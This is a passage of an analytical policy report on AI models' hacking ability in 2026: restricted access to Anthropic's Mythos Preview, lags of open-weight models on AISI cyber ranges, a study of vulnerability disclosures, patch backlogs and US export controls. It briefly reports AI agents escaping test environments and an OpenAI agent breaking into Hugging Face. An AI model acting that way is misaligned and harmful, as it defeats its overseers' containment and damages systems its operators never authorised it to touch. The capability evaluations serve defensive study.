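Woodward and Rogoyski think a dependent state most needs the ability to evaluate, contain and operate whatever models it can get. By this reasoning, the institutions around a model matter more than who owns it. Europe's patching record supports them, because many IT service providers are slow to patch and owning Mythos would not have made them faster. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) reports an ENISA survey in which 45 per cent of these providers took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems, and 43 per cent had gone a year without a cybersecurity assessment. Such firms run computers for other organisations, so one slow provider exposes all its customers.

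European officials mostly agree. In July, ENISA (2026) advised moving resources from finding flaws to ranking and fixing them, though it also wanted European organisations to have access to AI models and develop their own. CERT-EU writes in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* that "the race is about speed of adoption". The European Commission plans to match important open-source projects with sponsors who can lend them skilled people or AI tools, and to run a competition for systems that help security teams repair flaws. The best evidence for this view is CERT Polska, which got valuable results from a rented model because its researchers knew what to check.

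The argument has limits because some kinds of competence depend on access. The EU has hired a group led by the consulting firm Capgemini to develop tests of AI models' hacking ability (ITPro, *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*), but the group can't test the newest closed models before release unless their developers allow it. Bradshaw told the Australian inquiry that her agency was learning about AI agents escaping their test environments largely from the press and from voluntary conversations. The agency is capable and has access to the best models, but it still didn't know what was happening in the companies that made them. She therefore suggested that Australia might require developers to give it early access for testing.

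### Is the danger exaggerated?

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that export controls on software fail slowly, so a state locked out for months or years during rapid progress suffers real harm even if the controls eventually fail. Critics can say that such controls always fail, so nobody should worry about losing access. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, but the knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source code, and Washington dismantled most of the controls by 2000. How much harm a lockout does depends on how quickly rivals catch up. If Anthropic's forecast of six to twelve months is right, each lockout would be fairly short, but a country could face a new one with every new model.

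Another objection was that AI's hacking skills might level off, so older models would be good enough for longer. In the March tests, no public model had finished the simulated attack. Woodward and Rogoyski answered that it would be unwise to plan on a plateau, since the number of steps completed had risen nearly sixfold in eighteen months. The objection is weaker now, because by July the strongest closed models were finishing such an attack more than half the time.

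The most serious doubt is whether the June shutdown will ever be repeated. Officials relented within weeks, and American companies earn a growing share of their money abroad, which gives them a strong reason to resist another one. Woodward and Rogoyski think governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works, though they admit that they are generalising from a single case. Their view has some support, since OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 two weeks after the order, following discussions with the administration but without being ordered to. A government can take precautions without knowing whether a shutdown will happen again, because keeping a tested open-weight model ready costs little next to what most states spend on defence, and the model would be just as useful if a developer went bankrupt.

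## How far ahead the leading models are, and how quickly others catch up

A country that keeps an open-weight model in reserve needs to know how much worse that model is than the one it would replace. The same gap determines how long a vetted defender's head start lasts and how much a government gains by guarding a model. Researchers can measure the gap by comparing the leader's and follower's scores on the same test, or by counting the months until the follower matches something the leader could already do. The two measures can give very different impressions because models are improving so fast that one only a few months behind may fail a task the newest ones complete every time.

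### What the tests measure

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model attacks a deliberately flawed program or website and proves it succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of text. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has 96 cyber tasks of this general kind, ranging from some a data analyst might manage to some that require ten or more years of security experience. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 of them to compare models over time. Only eight of the 70 are at expert level, so each is worth 12.5 percentage points of the expert score. The exercises show whether a model has a particular skill, such as working out what a program does without its source code, but not whether it can carry out a whole attack.

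AISI tests models on simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. The best known, The Last Ones, imitates a company with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to complete 32 steps, ending with the theft of data. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. TechInformed points out that the later steps take longer and need more specialised knowledge, so a model that reaches step 16 has done much less than half the work. The range is also easier to attack than a real company's network because its builders deliberately left a route through it, and because nobody is watching, so setting off alarms has no consequences for the attacker.

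ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests how well models write exploits. Researchers give a model one of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and score how far it gets, from crashing the program, to reading and changing memory at will, to running any code on the victim's machine. The benchmark covers only one program and doesn't test the ability to find flaws, which Anthropic's partners wanted most.

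### The gap in spring and summer

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, its lead depended on the test. Mosk reports that it solved 73 per cent of AISI's expert exercises, which no model could solve a year earlier, and scored 57.2 on ExploitBench. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 on ExploitBench, and Anthropic's best public model, Opus 4.8, scored 38.1. But GPT-5.5 was about level on the expert exercises, solving 71.4 per cent to Mythos Preview's 68.6 in gentic.news's comparison. It also finished the range The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, against three for Mythos Preview. A second American company had therefore nearly caught up within weeks, except at writing exploits. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview then doubled its success rate on The Last Ones and became the first model to break into Cooling Tower,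 a simulated industrial control system.

Chinese open-weight models were much further back. In July AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 before its weights came out. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, and Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) gives the top American models' average as 76.2 per cent. At the last stage, running its own code on the target, K3 failed in all 41 tasks, while the top American models succeeded in 20 on average.

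K3 was still a clear improvement on the previous best open model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which scored 24 per cent on ExploitBench and reached step 11. From the one run in which K3 finished the range, the institutes concluded that it could attack small, badly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it a way in. Irregular, a company that tests models for hacking ability, reached a similar view in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. It found that K3 solved none of the challenges in the company's hardest set but was much better than GLM-5.2 at recovering from mistakes during a long attack.

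The gap is smaller for an ordinary criminal than these scores suggest. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, which the public can't do, whereas K3 attempted the attacks when asked. Defenders without special access can't switch off the safeguards either. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend it off, according to The Decoder. The full gap matters most to governments and vetted organisations, which can use closed models with fewer restrictions.

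### What changed in the autumn

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 4 September, scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, up from 78.5 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Alex Goryachev (2026). The benchmark can no longer distinguish between the best models. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the same model scored only 39.0 per cent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, and 42.4 per cent on a harder test called ExploitGym. One likely reason for the drop is that older flaws, and explanations of them, may have been in the model's training data. The scores on recent flaws are probably a better guide to what a model could do with a newly discovered one.

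Irregular also tested Astra, and reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved every exercise in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra scored 52 per cent for evading detection, against Sol's 51, and none of its attacks succeeded against fully hardened targets.

That last finding soon looked less reassuring. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described its hardest range so far, a fictional research company with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps. The models started on an outside machine without a password and had to obtain a scrambled copy of the administrator's password for the research network. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed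 every time. OpenAI had released Sol in July, about two months before a model that succeeded in every run it finished.

AISI had not expected any public model to solve the range in 2026, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* (2026). Besides running known tools, the models formed theories about how the defences worked, tested those theories, and built or repaired their own software. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's median run at 15.4 hours and $168. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

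The result has large caveats. A mistake in the router's settings let the models fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected servers without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network had no cloud services, which most real organisations use, and no security staff. Irregular's flat score for evasion suggests that staff would have made a difference. On the other hand, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* notes that the network may have been better protected than many real ones, and AISI regards its results as "a floor, not a ceiling" (quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). AISI has so far reported results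 on Zero Energy only for OpenAI's models, so they can't be used to rank the American companies.

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more computing power spent on the later stages of training. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical programming, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent, ahead of GPT-6 Astra (58.2) and just behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5 (66.4). It scored 81 per cent on Moonshot's own hacking test, and The Next Web reported that K3 had scored 33 per cent on the same test.

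The 81 per cent isn't comparable with Astra's scores because the tests are different. But the open model programs as well as the American leaders and has more than doubled its predecessor's hacking score in three months, so it has probably passed the level K3 reached in July by a wide margin. This doesn't establish whether it could get into Zero Energy. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, expects open-weight models to have that ability during 2027.

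### Why estimates of the lag differ

Most estimates put open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones in 2026. CAISI's figure is the time between the releases of the two models it found to be similar.

| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Open models of January to September 2025, all cyber tests | 6–10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6, hacking exercises | 4 months |
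| AISI | GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.5, The Last Ones | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) | GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6, cyber tests | 4 months |
| Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* | GLM-5.3 and earlier closed models, an index of cyber ability | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open and closed models since January 2026, general ability | 4 months on average |

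Part of the difference comes from what each researcher tested. Open models do better on short exercises than on long attacks, and GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones, then stalled. AISI doesn't know whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. It also treats results from ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few. Barry's index and the general one both come from the research group Epoch AI, so differences in method between organisations probably don't fully explain the longer lag on hacking.

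The timing of the comparison matters more. AISI compared GLM-5.2 with models from before April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps it had ever measured. A follower can therefore be close behind the old leaders and still far behind the new ones. K3 completed 17 steps in July, about as many as Opus 4.6 had in February, which is a lag of five months. But K3's score of 32 on ExploitBench was still far below Mythos Preview's 57, and nobody could then say how long closing that gap would take. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will match the April jump. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, so a lag of four to seven months would give an open model its abilities between January and April 2027. That fits Haigh's forecast, but it assumes that the jump is no harder to copy than earlier ones were.

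These figures are all based on release dates, so they also understate the lead held by a developer's own staff and sometimes a few outsiders, who can use a model before its release. Anthropic's launch partners were using Mythos Preview in March, before the public had heard of it, and OpenAI was assessing Astra in August, the month before it released the model.

Evaluations can also understate what open models can do. AISI did not tune its set-up to get the best out of them and says that it probably underestimated them slightly. Someone who downloads the weights can spend as long as they like tuning the set-up. On CAISI's combined scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise an even chance to about 91 per cent. The scale works well when a model has been tested on many kinds of task, but K3's position rests on the 41 tasks in ExploitBench alone,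 which is why its margin of error is so wide.

### What helps followers catch up

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, is probably the most disputed shortcut. The White House alleges that Moonshot trained K3 on the answers of Anthropic's Fable 5. If so, that may help explain why K3 was so much better at programming than at writing exploits, as The Decoder suggested in July. Fable's filters hand dangerous requests to a weaker model, so K3 would not have learned from Fable's own answers to them. The filters would then have slowed Anthropic's imitators as well as its customers. That protection may not last, because Mythos Preview's hacking ability grew out of its general skill at programming and working alone, and an imitator that copies that skill has most of what it needs to develop the same ability.

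Ideas also spread through research papers and the movement of staff. Woodward and Rogoyski recall a leaked 2023 Google memo arguing that AI companies have "no moat", meaning that nothing fundamental stops one from overtaking another. That has held up well among the big American companies, but less well for open models, which have always trailed on AISI's tests, although by less than they used to.

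Falling costs help followers too, though less than the prices suggest. At advertised prices, a full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, another Chinese open model. But V4-Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was never Anthropic's best model at hacking. A cheap model therefore mostly helps attackers who want to try many easy targets. Costs are also falling for the leading models. The median cost of breaking into Zero Energy was $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with its successor.

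### What keeps the leaders ahead

The leaders' biggest advantage is computing power, and most open-weight developers have much less of it than the American companies. K3.1 Pro makes this advantage look smaller than it did in the summer, because Moonshot got a large improvement without training a new model from scratch. It gave K3 more reinforcement learning (training with practice tasks and rewards), though this still required extra computing power.

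Leading companies can also hold back a stronger model and use it internally to find flaws, write code and develop its successor while competitors are still studying the public version. Outsiders usually learn of such a model only if the developer or an evaluator discloses it, so they can't measure this part of the lead.

Developers of open models can deliberately lengthen the lag, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed hacking material from the model's training data and practice tasks because it did not want to publish weights that would advance "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A similar version trained with that material scored 90.5 per cent on the company's test, compared with 81 per cent for the published one.

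It's good that Moonshot did this, but the effect is modest. The published model fails about twice as often as the unfiltered one and is still far better than K3. Moonshot kept the general programming skills, and anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further on the missing material. If more developers did the same, criminals would have to do some of the work that developers now do for them, but it would not stop a state.

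### Which kind of concentration lasts

Separate firms used OpenAI and Google models to find two flaws in PHP, which its maintainers fixed in October 2026. This is the best single piece of evidence that several developers' models can now find serious vulnerabilities, because people have searched PHP's code for decades and neither firm had built a model or used Mythos. Counting Anthropic, at least three American companies have models that can find critical flaws in important software. The case doesn't show that all three companies' models are equally good at exploiting such flaws, and it isn't evidence about Chinese or open-weight models.

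A single company therefore has a particular ability to itself only temporarily. Mythos Preview's lead on expert exercises lasted a few weeks, and OpenAI's newer models passed its April score on ExploitBench by July. The group of companies that reaches each new ability first stays small for longer, because each jump requires more computing power than the one before. Restricting who may use a given model can keep attackers from the newest ability for some months, but the restriction becomes less useful as other models match it.

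States' power over access is the most durable of the three, because the leading closed models all come from American companies and the best open-weight models come from China. This could change if a third country built a leading model or if open models caught up completely, but neither looks likely in the next year or two.

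## Whether selective access makes software safer

A lead of a few months over attackers helps only if defenders use it to fix flaws that attackers would have exploited. The companies in Project Glasswing found more flaws, but it is harder to show that anyone is safer as a result. A flaw reported by a model has to be confirmed by a reviewer and fixed by a maintainer, and a system administrator has to install the fix, before any machine becomes harder to break into. The most careful attempt to measure the effect so far is Mosk's November 2026 study, which uses public records of disclosed flaws to compare firms that had Mythos Preview with firms that could not get it.

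### What the firms with access published

Mosk tracked 13 firms with early access (the launch partners and IBM) and 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms barred throughout. For each firm, he counted the flaws in its products published each month from October 2025 to September 2026, six months either side of the launch. Nearly all of these flaws are CVE entries.

Comparing counts before and after access would mislead, because AI tools were spreading everywhere and firms might have published more flaws anyway. Economists handle this with a method called difference-in-differences, which uses firms without access to estimate how many flaws the other firms would have published without it. Suppose a firm with access goes from 10 published flaws a month to 30, while a firm without it goes from 10 to 15. The second firm's increase suggests that the first would have reached 15 without access,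 so the method credits access with only the doubling from 15 to 30, not the whole tripling. Logarithms turn such ratios into subtractions, so the effect here is ln 3 − ln 1.5 = ln 2, or about 0.69. Mosk adds 1 to every count before taking the logarithm, because many small firms publish nothing in a given month and zero has no logarithm.

His estimate for the 13 firms is 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.19, a firm with access published roughly 119 per cent more flaws than it otherwise would have. Those firms had averaged 29 a month before the launch. Adding the 1 to that average and taking 119 per cent of 30 gives about 36 extra flaws per firm each month, or some 470 across all 13.

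High-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times their expected number, so the increase was not just in minor flaws. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, rose about as much as the memory errors that AI finds most easily. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the entry fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of entries that had waited more than three months hardly changed, so the firms were not publishing a backlog of old reports.

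The method assumes that published flaws would have grown at the same rate in both groups if nobody had received Mythos. Mosk found no significant divergence in the months before access, and the effect vanished when he tested a launch date one year earlier. He also checked whether Beijing had started suppressing disclosures, which would have made the firms with access look better than they were, but published flaws in Chinese products rose from 157 a month to 193. The result still calls for some caution because most of the 267 Chinese firms are tiny. They averaged 0.6 flaws a month each, and five of them account for about two thirds of the total. With only the 27 best-known Chinese firms in the comparison, the rise shrinks to about 90 per cent.

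### How much of the rise came from Mythos

Chinese firms could not use any of the leading American models, so comparing them with American giants measures more than the effect of one restricted model. Mosk therefore ran a second comparison, with 26 large non-Chinese firms such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel. The estimate fell to 0.339, which corresponds to a rise of only about 40 per cent (e^0.339 ≈ 1.40). The margin of error runs from a slight fall to a doubling. If access had made no difference, chance would still produce a gap this large 3 to 10 times in a hundred, depending on the test.

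The 40 per cent figure may be too low. The comparison stops in May 2026 because Anthropic expanded the programme in June, and the gap with Chinese firms was smaller in the first two months than it became later. At least one of the 26 firms counted as having no access also had it. Anthropic's May update described what its partner Cloudflare, one of the 26, had found with Mythos Preview. There may be others, because more than 40 organisations that Anthropic has never named received the model in April. Counting firms with access as "no access" makes the comparison understate the effect of access.

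Other evidence points the opposite way. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, and anyone outside the barred countries could buy it. When Mosk allowed the 13 firms a separate jump from that month, the estimated effect of Mythos fell from 0.784 to 0.486, equivalent to an increase of about 63 per cent, and the February jump was nearly as big. This split somewhat understates the effect of Mythos, since the launch partners were already using it in March. But a good part of the doubling seems to have started with Opus 4.6, which required no vetting.

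Data on who found the flaws raise a similar doubt. The clearest sign that the model helped is that the average firm with access published 4 flaws a month found by its own staff before the launch and 32 a month afterwards. But reports from outsiders, few of whom would have had Mythos, rose more in absolute terms, from 18 a month to 54.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) offers money as another explanation. Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million in credits for this kind of search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as many attempts. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview was clearly better than its predecessors at writing exploits, but finds it much less clear that it was better at discovering flaws on a fixed budget. Its advantage in discovery was probably that it raised fewer false alarms, which matters when human reviewers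 are scarce. In curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool whose maintainers had already run several AI scanners over the code, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms.

The surge also went well beyond Glasswing's members. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) records 17,223 new CVE entries in November 2026, more than four times the monthly average for 2025. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) reviewed the published evidence in *SoK* and concluded that AI agents could find, confirm and patch real flaws without human help by October 2025, before any of the restricted models existed. Early access to Mythos probably raised disclosure at the chosen firms by about half. Public models, free credits and the sudden popularity of bug-hunting could account for the rest.

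### Flaws found and flaws published

The model has found more flaws than have been published. By 22 May Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month, counting all severities, at 13 of those organisations. The two figures cover different groups of firms, but the gap is so large that most of it must be flaws that were known but not yet published.

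Mosk's figures miss some of the benefit of early access, particularly at cloud companies and banks, because a company that finds a flaw in servers that only it runs can fix it without publishing a CVE entry. Cloudflare told Anthropic that it had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious, but Mosk's table shows no published flaws for Cloudflare in April or May. JPMorganChase, one of the 13, has none in the entire period.

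Firefox is the clearest example of finding and fixing vulnerabilities together. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that version 150 of the browser included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities, all found in a first evaluation of an early version of Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 had led to 22 security fixes in version 148. Mozilla says a single such bug in a well-defended program would have been a red alert in 2025.

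Mozilla draws an optimistic conclusion from this. Attackers used to have an advantage because people could find flaws that machines missed, so a team willing to spend months on one program would eventually get in. Mozilla argues that attackers lose this advantage if a machine can find every flaw a skilled person can. It also believes that the number of flaws is finite and that defenders can now find them all. The results from curl fit this idea, since few flaws turned up in code that others had already scanned thoroughly. Older research is mixed. Lbath and colleagues cite one study that found no clear depletion of flaws in mature software and another that found a decline in OpenBSD after years of audits. Mozilla adds that AI-written code could become too complicated for people to understand, and new flaws might then appear as fast as old ones disappear.

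### Whether attackers did less damage

Mosk finds that before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4 of every 100 flaws in the 13 firms' products within a month of publication. After the launch, that rate fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the rate for Chinese firms, a drop of about two thirds.

This sounds like a large gain in safety, but a share can fall because its denominator grows. Take 100 published flaws, of which attackers exploit 1.4. Now let a model add 120 more that no attacker was using:

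- Before: 1.4 ÷ 100 = 1.4 per cent
- After: 1.4 ÷ 220 = 0.64 per cent

In this example, the share has dropped by more than half even though attackers have exploited as many flaws as before. The drop is about 0.8 points, well within the margin of error of the 0.9 that Mosk measured.

The number of exploited flaws is therefore a better guide than the share. Both before and after the launch, the 13 firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. Mosk acknowledges this and attributes the lower share to dilution. His post-launch data cover only April and May, and the counts are large enough to rule out a doubling of exploited flaws but too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall.

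Zero-days matter most here, because a defender who finds a flaw first can fix it before an attacker finds it. The zero-day share, meaning the share of the firms' published flaws that attackers were already using, fell by about 70 per cent relative to Chinese firms and by about 60 per cent relative to the other large firms. Here too, adding thousands of flaws found by scanning code lowers the share almost automatically, because scanning finds flaws without an attack, whereas many zero-days come to light when someone notices one.

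The number of zero-days would fall if early access were depriving attackers of flaws to exploit, but so far it hasn't. That isn't surprising after so few months. Attackers had probably developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September before the launch, and the 13 firms see only about four a month, so even a large drop would be hard to detect. Mosk has established that attackers were not using the added flaws. How much safer the programme made software depends on whether attackers would have used those flaws later.

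An older estimate, cited by Lbath and colleagues, suggests that other people independently find only about 5.7 per cent of privately held zero-days each year. At that rate, if 1,000 hidden flaws were fixed, perhaps 57 of them would otherwise have been rediscovered in the first year, some by other defenders. The estimate dates from when people searched for flaws slowly by hand. It is almost certainly too low now that two firms using different companies' models can find the same flaws in PHP within days. Fixing flaws early becomes more valuable as rediscovery becomes more common.

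Published exploit code for the 13 firms' flaws grew by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures, which should worry organizations that patch slowly. Much of this code comes from researchers who publish demonstrations, and most of it is never used in an attack. The new flaws also scored as high as the old ones on a standard system for predicting whether attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. Attackers apparently had more flaws to choose from than they had time to use, but this limit protects software only as long as attacks still take scarce human effort.

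### Who repairs all this

Repairs appear to have kept up. Mosk studied flaws reported to vendors between October 2025 and June 2026 by the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers. Vendors with Mythos did not take longer than others to fix them, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 per cent. Linux distributions such as Debian and Ubuntu still took a median of one day to package fixes for their users.

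Both measures leave out flaws that nobody has fixed, which is where a backlog would be. Anthropic (2026) keeps a running tally of what its models have found in open-source software, and on 2 November it read as follows:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without a check | 5,087 |
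| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Almost seven months after the launch, about one in eight reported flaws had a known patch. The first bottleneck comes before flaws reach the maintainers. Reviewers had looked at about a sixth of the candidates, and Anthropic had forwarded only 1,862 of the 6,009 they confirmed. Some of the others were already known or not worth fixing, but Anthropic says many are real flaws it has not had the capacity to report. In May it had put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but that average could include only flaws that already had patches, so it is a poor guide to the ones still waiting.

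*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) describes this as a queue. If AI multiplies the rate at which flaws arrive, the queue stays stable only if repairs keep pace or somebody removes the reports that don't matter. If a scanner finds ten times as many flaws but the same three volunteers have to fix them, it mostly gives them a longer list, and choosing what to fix first matters more than finding new flaws. Rushed fixes can also be incomplete. In a study that Lbath and colleagues cite, about 7 per cent of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely.

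Organisations were already falling behind on installing fixes. According to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), 31 per cent of breaches started with an exploited vulnerability, which overtook stolen passwords for the first time in the report's 19 years. The number of critical flaws that organisations had to patch rose by 50 per cent (CPO Magazine, 2026), while the share of known exploited flaws that they fully fixed fell to 26 per cent, from 38 per cent the year before (Information Security Buzz, 2026). They patched more than before but still lost ground, according to Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR* (2026).

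### Where the outside researchers went

Large software makers pay independent researchers bug bounties for finding flaws. Glasswing made these companies competitors to the researchers, since a vendor with Mythos could find the same flaws itself. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers credited with a flaw in 2024 and sorted them by how much of their earlier work was on the 13 firms' code.

A researcher who had worked only on that code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws in it after the launch than one who had never worked on it. The same researcher reported about two and a half times as many flaws in other non-Chinese firms' code, and was just as likely to publish something in a given month. These researchers kept looking for flaws but moved to programs whose makers had no comparable model.

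The drop is large in percentage terms but small in absolute terms, because most researchers find very few flaws. Among the 981 who had done more than half their work on the 13 firms' code, it averages about one flaw per person every two years. Part of the drop may have begun earlier, since their reports to those firms were already slowly declining during 2025. The firms did not run short of outside help, because newcomers more than replaced the researchers who left.

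Firms without the restricted model still got some benefit from it, because skilled researchers turned to their code instead. However, Mosk measured what researchers published, not what they earned, and he mentions signs that bounties have been losing value. If bounties keep falling, some researchers may eventually stop. The expansion of Glasswing in June had no measurable effect on researchers who worked on other firms' code, possibly because it reached only some of that code.

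### What a head start leaves for users

Open-weight models have lately matched leading ones after four to seven months. Suppose chosen defenders get early access to a new model and find a flaw on the first day. If the software's maker then takes three months to produce a fix, the customary 90-day limit, the people who run the software have one to four months to install it before anyone can download a model that would find the same flaw.

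The answer depends heavily on the time to fix:

| Time to produce the fix | Left to install if the lag is 4 months | Left to install if the lag is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks (Anthropic's average in May) | About 3½ months | About 6½ months |
| Three months | 1 month | 4 months |
| 110 days | About 12 days | Just under 3½ months |

The last row is closest to what big companies did before Mythos. Mosk's figures imply that the firms with access typically took about 110 days to fix a flaw reported through the Zero Day Initiative and fixed only 28 per cent of such flaws within 90 days.

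Whether the time left is enough depends on how fast organisations patch. The median organisation in Verizon's data took 43 days to fix a flaw fully, so with one month left, more than half would still be exposed when the rival model arrived. Four months is enough for the median organisation but not for the slowest. Lbath and colleagues cite research showing that a patch for software on office computers can take more than six months to reach 90 per cent of the machines.

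The example generously assumes that defenders find the flaw on the first day and report it at once. If the flaw instead sits among the unreviewed candidates for five months, most or all of the head start is gone before the maintainer hears of it. But the head start could be longer than the example assumes, because the jump in ability in April 2026 was unusually large and open models could take more than seven months to copy it.

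It also leaves out the patch, which reveals the flaw to anyone who studies it. The quiet period for that flaw ends the day the patch is released, so early access can briefly make things worse for people who install updates late. There is little sign of that harm so far. Of the flaws the 13 firms published in the launch period, Mosk found only five that attackers first exploited within 90 days after disclosure, too few for him to say whether attackers are getting faster. Lbath and colleagues see no noticeable change in the time from disclosure to attack, though VulnCheck's median for the first half of 2026 was a third shorter than for 2025.

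### Who gains and who is left exposed

Selective access most clearly benefits people whose software updates itself and comes from a well-staffed maker. Firefox users got 271 repairs by restarting the browser, whether they lived in Ohio or Shanghai. Cloud customers also benefit, because the provider repairs its own servers and customers have nothing to install. Selective access has probably made software safer for these users, although nobody can yet point to attacks it prevented.

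Users of open-source software are in a less certain position. Developers of this software often received the findings without having to apply for access to the model, but most of the flaws Anthropic reported to them still had no known patch in November.

Hospitals, factories and local governments with old equipment gain least from the search for flaws, because some can't install a fix and others never get one. As more flaws are published, they face more work or more risk. Anthropic's advice to them is mostly old-fashioned: stricter default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and thorough logs. These measures help even when no patch exists, and none requires access to Mythos.

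Selective access by design leaves out the customers of excluded firms. Before the launch, 41 per cent of the published flaws in Chinese products were memory errors, the kind AI finds most easily, against 33 per cent at the firms with access. Attackers who obtain a Mythos-class model will therefore find Chinese code at least as rewarding to search, and its makers will have had only weaker tools to search it first. Some researchers displaced from the big American firms seem to have moved to Chinese code, which may help a little, although that estimate rests on very few people. Mosk found that the first public evidence of an attack on a Chinese product's flaw typically comes 175 days after the flaw is published, while for the 13 firms it comes on the same day. Many of the products at risk are cheap routers and cameras, which attackers already add in large numbers to networks of infected devices.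 Attackers use those networks against other people's systems, so a company that had Mythos from the first day can still be attacked through a router whose maker never had it.

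## Whether export controls can keep the capability at home

Chinese firms went without Mythos because Anthropic would not sell to them, and Anthropic could have changed its mind. An export control takes that choice away from the company. In June 2026 the US government imposed one on Anthropic's two newest models for eighteen days, the first time it had applied export law to an AI model rather than to the chips that train it. Such a control keeps a capability at home only if the law covers the way foreigners use the model and they can't get something nearly as good from someone else.

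### How American export law works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. These cover goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use another item, such as the design of an engine part. Whether an exporter needs a licence usually depends on the item, the country, the customer and what the customer plans to do with it.

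If an American company gives controlled technology to a foreign engineer in its California office, the regulations treat this as an export to the engineer's home country, known as a deemed export. The rule doesn't cover US citizens or permanent residents, so a French engineer with a green card can see the technology, but a French colleague on a temporary visa can't until the company gets a licence.

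Public rules take time to write, so when BIS is in a hurry, it can send a single company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires a licence for certain exports. The public doesn't see the letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from particular buyers, often before publishing a broader rule.

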